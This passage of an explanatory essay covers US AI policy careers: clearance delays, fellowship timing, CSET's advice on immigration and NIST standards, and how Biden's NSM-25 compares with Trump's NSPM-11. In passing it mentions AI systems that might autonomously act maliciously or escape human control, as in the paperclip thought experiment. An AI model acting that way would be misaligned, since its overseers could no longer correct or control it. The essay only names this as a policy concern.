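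That last rule supports Collins's suspicion that the government was too cautious. He pointed out that an official who approves one future spy will look terrible, while nobody will blame an official who turns away 50 people with excellent knowledge of Chinese politics. Toner also guessed that the government was too cautious, which left it with China experts who had hardly been there, though she said it was hard to judge without seeing the classified evidence.

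Getting a clearance with foreign ties has probably become harder since 2019. A lawyer with more than 25 years of clearance cases wrote for ClearanceJobs that contacts in rival countries now bring closer scrutiny and can lead to long delays. Investigators also struggle to reach people who knew an applicant during recent time abroad. A specialist named Henderson told Lindy Kyzer that a foreign national's recommendation was "kind of worthless" for a clearance. Someone who goes to China should therefore keep records of addresses and dates, and stay in touch with Americans who knew them there.

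### Two applicants

Suppose an American with a new doctorate in machine learning decides in December 2026 to move into policy. She can apply to CSET or an agency right away. If she prefers Horizon and its next round follows the same calendar, she will apply by August 2027, get an offer that November and start in the summer of 2028, about a year and a half after her decision. She can use the wait to learn how the Pentagon or the Commerce Department works.

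Waiting for her clearance could take up much of the fellowship. If an agency begins the process in mid-May 2028 and takes the contractors' average of 243 days, she will get a Top Secret clearance in mid-January 2029. A 12-month fellowship that began in July would then be half over. Before accepting, she should ask the agency whether she can start based on a preliminary decision, what she could do without classified access, and whether a second year is likely.

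The other applicant is an Australian with a master's degree from Beijing and no right to work in the United States. He can't get the clearance he would need for senior security work, and most executive branch jobs are closed to him. Think tanks can hire him if he has permission to work. A US master's would let him come to Washington on a student visa and normally work for a year afterwards, or up to three years if the degree is in science or technology. He would then need an employer to sponsor a work visa. Goss Associates' *Immigration Employment Based Options* (2026), a set of slides by immigration lawyers, says some people can apply for a green card without an employer. It also warns that policy is changing rapidly and that visas are getting closer scrutiny. He should pay for legal advice before he chooses a degree.

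His route to a clearance might take about 12 years: two for the degree, three to get a green card, five as a permanent resident, one to become a citizen and one for the clearance itself. The three years for the green card are a guess, and people born in China or India often wait far longer. If he married an American, he could usually apply for citizenship after three years as a permanent resident. With a green card he could also apply for many jobs in Congress, and to Horizon if it kept its earlier rules. By the time an adjudicator read his file, his studies in Beijing would be more than a decade old. That would help him, provided any remaining ties there were not close and he had listed them.

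## Doing the work: getting advice used, and how long its effects last

### Learning how an office works

New officials have to learn how things get done before they can change anything, and sometimes only one colleague knows. Collins gave Wiblin and Harris the half-joking example of a simple form that only Jim knows how to file. A newcomer can catch Jim only at 10:30, when he gets his sandwich, and Jim knows nothing about the other end of the building. Collins accepted that some of this secrecy prevents leaks, but he thought leak prevention explained only a small part of the secrecy.

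Besides meeting people for coffee, he wanted someone to write about how Washington works. He had relied heavily on explanatory blog posts when he was studying machine learning, and he said that anyone who documented Washington with the same energy would be "invaluable", especially to people arriving from technology companies. A few such guides exist. Alongside the interview, 80,000 Hours linked to *Policy Entrepreneurship at the White House* by Tom Kalil, who worked there for 16 years.

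Someone in their first months in a job is well placed to write a guide, because they still notice what is confusing. They will probably have to leave out the most useful part, who has real influence, since few officials would want their name on such a document. Notes on procedure are safer, and they also help successors, because most White House staff leave within two years.

### How CSET reached officials

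Most of CSET's work in 2019 was research projects that took several months. Toner told Wiblin and Harris that the topics came out of conversations with officials, but the researchers decided how to frame each question. For most projects, they planned to publish a long report and something shorter, such as a newspaper opinion piece. They could then take the results to people in government. Toner said a new report was "always a good excuse" to get in touch, and it gave officials an excuse to invite the researchers in.

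CSET also gave quick answers to narrower questions from particular agencies and offices. Toner warned that such a new centre might soon work differently.

Quick answers matter because government deadlines are short. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the security agencies to move faster on AI, and the order (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026) gave officials 90 or 120 days for most of its tasks. A research project of several months that started the day the order was announced would often finish too late, so advice on that timetable has to come from existing research.

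### Immigration: a change that does not need Congress

CSET's immigration project had to get round a political problem. Toner had heard from someone with long experience of the subject that any immigration bill, however small, would "snowball" into comprehensive reform, which nobody wanted to deal with. Collins thought this happened because both parties favoured skilled immigration, but each knew the other wanted it too and held out for something in return. The left might ask for more asylum seekers and the right for a border wall, so a proposal could fail even though almost everyone supported it.

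CSET was looking for changes that needed no new law, and this was leading to recommendations on the application process for the H-1B (the main visa for skilled workers), the green card process, and how the organisations that screen applicants spend their money.

Five years later the White House took a similar route, with measures that did not require a vote in Congress. In *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, Biden (2024) made it a national security priority to let foreign AI experts enter and work in the country. He told the State, Defense and Homeland Security departments to use all their existing legal powers to attract these experts. He also asked officials to consider processing their visas faster and sending fewer applicants for extra security checks.

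This evidence doesn't show that CSET deserves the credit. The idea was obvious and had many supporters, and Wiblin had heard the economist Tyler Cowen make much the same argument before CSET published its paper.

### Standards: a request that one agency can act on

No particular official has to act on a general opinion such as "the government should test AI." CSET found a better opportunity to give advice in 2019. A presidential order in February had required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to plan the government's role in AI standards. NIST asked the public for ideas in *Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2019), a notice published on 1 May.

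CSET replied with its *Comment on NIST Draft Standards for Reliable, Robust and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, asking NIST to create a National AI Testbed, which Toner described as a place to test and evaluate different AI products. CSET argued that standards for trustworthy AI should rest on basic research into what makes a system trustworthy, and that the testbed would support this research. Toner thought the technical standards would be very hard to write, but that institutions around the world would probably adopt them once they were written.

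CSET sent NIST further suggestions on its draft in *Comment on NIST Plan for Federal Engagement in AI Standards Development*. NIST (2019) issued its final plan in August, about 100 days after the first notice. Beginners can use this route too, since anyone can answer a public request for comments. An agency that makes such a request has already decided to act and needs material.

The effect of CSET's comment is hard to judge. In 2023 Collins still described AI testing as "the Wild West", and he said clearer benchmarks and standards were about as close as one could get to an obviously good policy. In 2024 a memorandum from Biden put NIST's AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of CAISI, in charge of voluntary tests of the most advanced models. Trump's 2026 memorandum includes plans for an "AI test range" for national security. The general idea of government testing has lasted, but neither memorandum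 mentions CSET, and other people were proposing it too.

### Finding out who has to agree

Toner thought that being good at winning buy-in made "a huge difference" to how much a person could get done in government. Before putting out a policy document, an official needs to know who must approve it and what each of them is trying to achieve. The same is true in any large company or university, but the US government has far more people to satisfy.

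One order in NSPM-11 shows how many officials a single task can involve. Trump told the head of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, to start setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside government who could help the security agencies when needed. The head must coordinate with the secretary of homeland security and consult seven other senior officials and the intelligence agencies, all within 120 days.

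These people will worry about different things. The budget director will probably ask what the reserve costs, and the intelligence agencies will ask how to vet its members. The personnel office may want to know whether experts can legally keep their company jobs. A junior official who discovers the third objection only after settling the first two could lose weeks, so it is quicker to ask each office at the start what would make it refuse.

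People outside government can also defeat a policy. Toner's example was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019. OpenAI held back the full version because it feared misuse, and many AI researchers were outraged, even though the company had explained its reasons. Toner expected a worse reaction if the government restricted publication. An official planning such a rule doesn't need researchers' formal approval, but should still talk to them first.

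### Speaking so that officials listen

Collins advised technical people to read political news and some policy documents before trying to explain anything, to learn how officials usually describe things. They should cut technical terms and the philosophical abstraction that works well in other settings. They should also describe a concrete harm and consider what the listener is rewarded for at work. A group of senators will need a different explanation from a team at OSTP.

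His example of a good question was whether a hostile country or a terrorist group could use a specific AI capability to kill a huge number of people. Security officials have worried about biological and chemical weapons for decades, so they know how to approach that question. His example of a bad approach was the paperclip story, a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips kills everyone to make more. Policymakers who don't know the story will probably stop listening.

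But the concern behind the story is familiar to them. Any official who has set a target for a contractor knows that people may meet the target but miss its purpose. Collins also found that many more officials worried about particular failures, such as a model turning out racist against its makers' wishes, than would have called "alignment risk" a serious problem.

Both presidents' memorandums contain good examples of this translation. Biden asked for tests of whether a model could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" or automate the development of other models that could. NSPM-11 defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. Someone with a paper on AI systems that escape human control could describe it in these terms and send it to the office responsible for them.

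Toner checked claims about AI by replacing "AI" with "advanced statistics" and seeing whether the sentence still made sense, a trick she thought came from Ryan Calo of the University of Washington. "We must keep advanced statistics inside our borders" does not make sense, for example. The trick works for claims about the whole field, but Toner treated a single trained model differently, and much of today's policy is about single models. Klare (2026) reports in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that a June 2026 order has the National Security Agency decide which models are advanced enough for a voluntary government review before release.

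Collins's most doubtful tip was to use Washington's worry about China. A policymaker who might dismiss AI safety as utopian could be interested to hear that leading the field would bring the country scientific prestige. Collins said this worked for people willing to "cheapen" themselves a little, and he warned against taking it too far.

The warning deserves more weight than he gave it, because the same argument can support the opposite policy. According to Klare, the Trump administration also described AI as a race, mainly with China, in July 2025, and concluded that it should remove rules that slowed American companies down. An adviser who has justified safety research only as a way to beat China has little to say when somebody claims that it is slowing the country down, so it is better to give the real reason for the research as well.

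### Does "superintelligence" still put officials off?

In 2023 Collins said that several "sci-fi, tinfoil-hat concerns" had become more respectable, but that officials still took them less seriously when people used the language of science fiction. That language has since become official. In September 2026 the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The term "super intelligence" is also in the names of Clayton's task force and of CAISSI. In May, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) had argued that the two countries could now discuss the most extreme risks, which had been impossible before.

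An adviser can therefore use the word with little risk of ridicule. Collins's advice to be concrete has held up better, since even a dialogue with "super intelligence" in its name needs someone to propose what officials should discuss first. Before the talks, one person quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) expected the two sides to begin with basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommended limiting the talks to cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, and including technical experts in both delegations.

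### What officials do not ask about

CSET's work was useful because it started from officials' questions, but officials can only ask about what they have already heard of. In 2019 Toner kept general AI for her weekend reading and described Washington's scepticism about it as healthy. By November 2025 she had returned to the 80,000 Hours podcast for an interview listed as CSET's *The Geopolitics of AGI* (2025).

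Besides general AI, another gap was terrorists and other groups outside government, which Toner had thought less about. CSET's early work was mostly on competition with China because officials were asking about it. In 2026, a main reason for the Trump administration's new caution was Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that was very good at finding flaws in computer code. Klare describes the fear that malicious users could use it to break into sensitive systems. Toner had already expected by 2019 that machine learning would become useful for hacking.

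CSET may still have chosen well. A new think tank that wrote about superintelligence in 2019 would have had few readers in government and might have lost some of their trust. Research on an immediate question can also be useful later. Collins praised CSET's work on how companies make and supply computer chips, which it did when few think tanks writing about AI understood the subject in depth. That knowledge remained useful as AI changed.

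But a think tank that only answers current questions will have nothing ready when the questions change. Collins pointed out that AI research had moved within a few years from systems that learned in simulated environments to large language models, and he warned that policies written only for the latest kind of system could soon be out of date. A think tank could set aside perhaps a tenth of its time for subjects officials have not yet raised. Its donors would have to accept that no one in government will ever read some of those papers.

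### Did AI stay out of party politics?

When asked in 2023 whether AI would become a partisan issue, Collins said he "would love to say no". He saw no inherent reason for AI to divide the parties, but he would have said the same of vaccines. His one reason for hope, which he called somewhat depressing, was that both parties wanted to compete with China.

The elections of November 2026 partly bear him out. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* concluded that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The AI industry's campaign groups did poorly, and groups that favoured stronger safety rules did well. This looks more like a dispute between the industry and its critics than one between Democrats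 and Republicans. However, the parties' shared complaints were about domestic issues, so competition with China does not explain their agreement.

Presidents have been more partisan. Three days after taking office in January 2025, Trump told senior officials to end Biden's measures to regulate advanced AI. When he replaced Biden's memorandum in 2026, the White House accused it of burdening the agencies with "ideological mandates" (*President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*). An adviser should expect a new president to cancel the previous president's documents, even on subjects where the two parties want similar things.

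### How long a policy lasts

Biden signed his memorandum, usually called NSM-25, on 24 October 2024, and Trump rescinded it on 5 June 2026, a little over 19 months later. Collins served in the White House that produced it, but it names no drafters, so it can help show how long such work lasts but not what Collins himself achieved.

Biden signed the order 88 days before he left office, so only the tasks with deadlines of 30 or 45 days fell due while he was president. Trump's officials inherited the rest, including progress reports due every year for at least five years. Someone who wants a presidential order carried out should try to get it signed early in the president's term.

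Much of the content survived in some form.

| Subject | NSM-25 (October 2024) | NSPM-11 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for military AI | A human chain of command | Commanders and agency heads, within the chain of command |
| Civil liberties | Detailed framework, with banned uses and yearly lists of high-impact systems | General duty to respect rights; new governance policy due within 90 days |
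| Testing | Voluntary tests of advanced models, led by NIST's AI Safety Institute | Testing methods from the security agencies, and a test range |
| Buying AI | Simpler purchasing, open to more companies | Faster purchasing from several companies, which must not be able to switch systems off |
| Staff | New hiring policies and faster clearances where possible | Special hiring and pay powers, and a reserve of outside experts |
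| Skilled immigration | A national security priority | Not mentioned |

Experts disagreed about how much the new memorandum changed. Two former security officials, Nguyen and Horowitz, assessed it for the Council on Foreign Relations in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz, who had worked on new technology at the Pentagon, found "more continuity than change", though he doubted that this White House would carry out the parts about accountability. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) called the memorandum a decisive shift towards rapid adoption. The privacy group EPIC thought it paid only "lip service" to constitutional rights, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

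They were partly judging different things. Horowitz is right that the principles are similar, and hardly anyone in either party would oppose accountable commanders or reliable systems. But Trump also cancelled the guidance associated with NSM-25, presumably including the detailed framework for how agencies should apply those principles. So an adviser who spent a year on the list of banned uses would have less left to show for it than one who wrote the paragraph on the chain of command.

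An idea can also return after a president has rejected it, as government testing of AI models did. The administration first removed Biden's rules, then introduced a government review of advanced models once it had seen what they could do. Nguyen notes that the work has moved from a civilian standards agency to the security agencies. Officials who kept good notes on the earlier tests could still help with the new ones, if asked.

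The advice on immigration fared worst. Going around Congress was sensible in 2019, but a president can usually cancel a predecessor's orders without Congress's approval. Cancelling the memorandum did not by itself reverse every visa rule that an agency had changed, but it removed the instruction to make further changes.

A law is harder to pass but also harder to undo. Nguyen wants Congress to put the main parts of NSPM-11, including the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance and money for independent testing, into the coming defence and intelligence bills. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so it can add a narrow provision on AI testing there without passing a separate bill. Provisions on skilled immigration would be much harder to add, because both parties would still want something in exchange.
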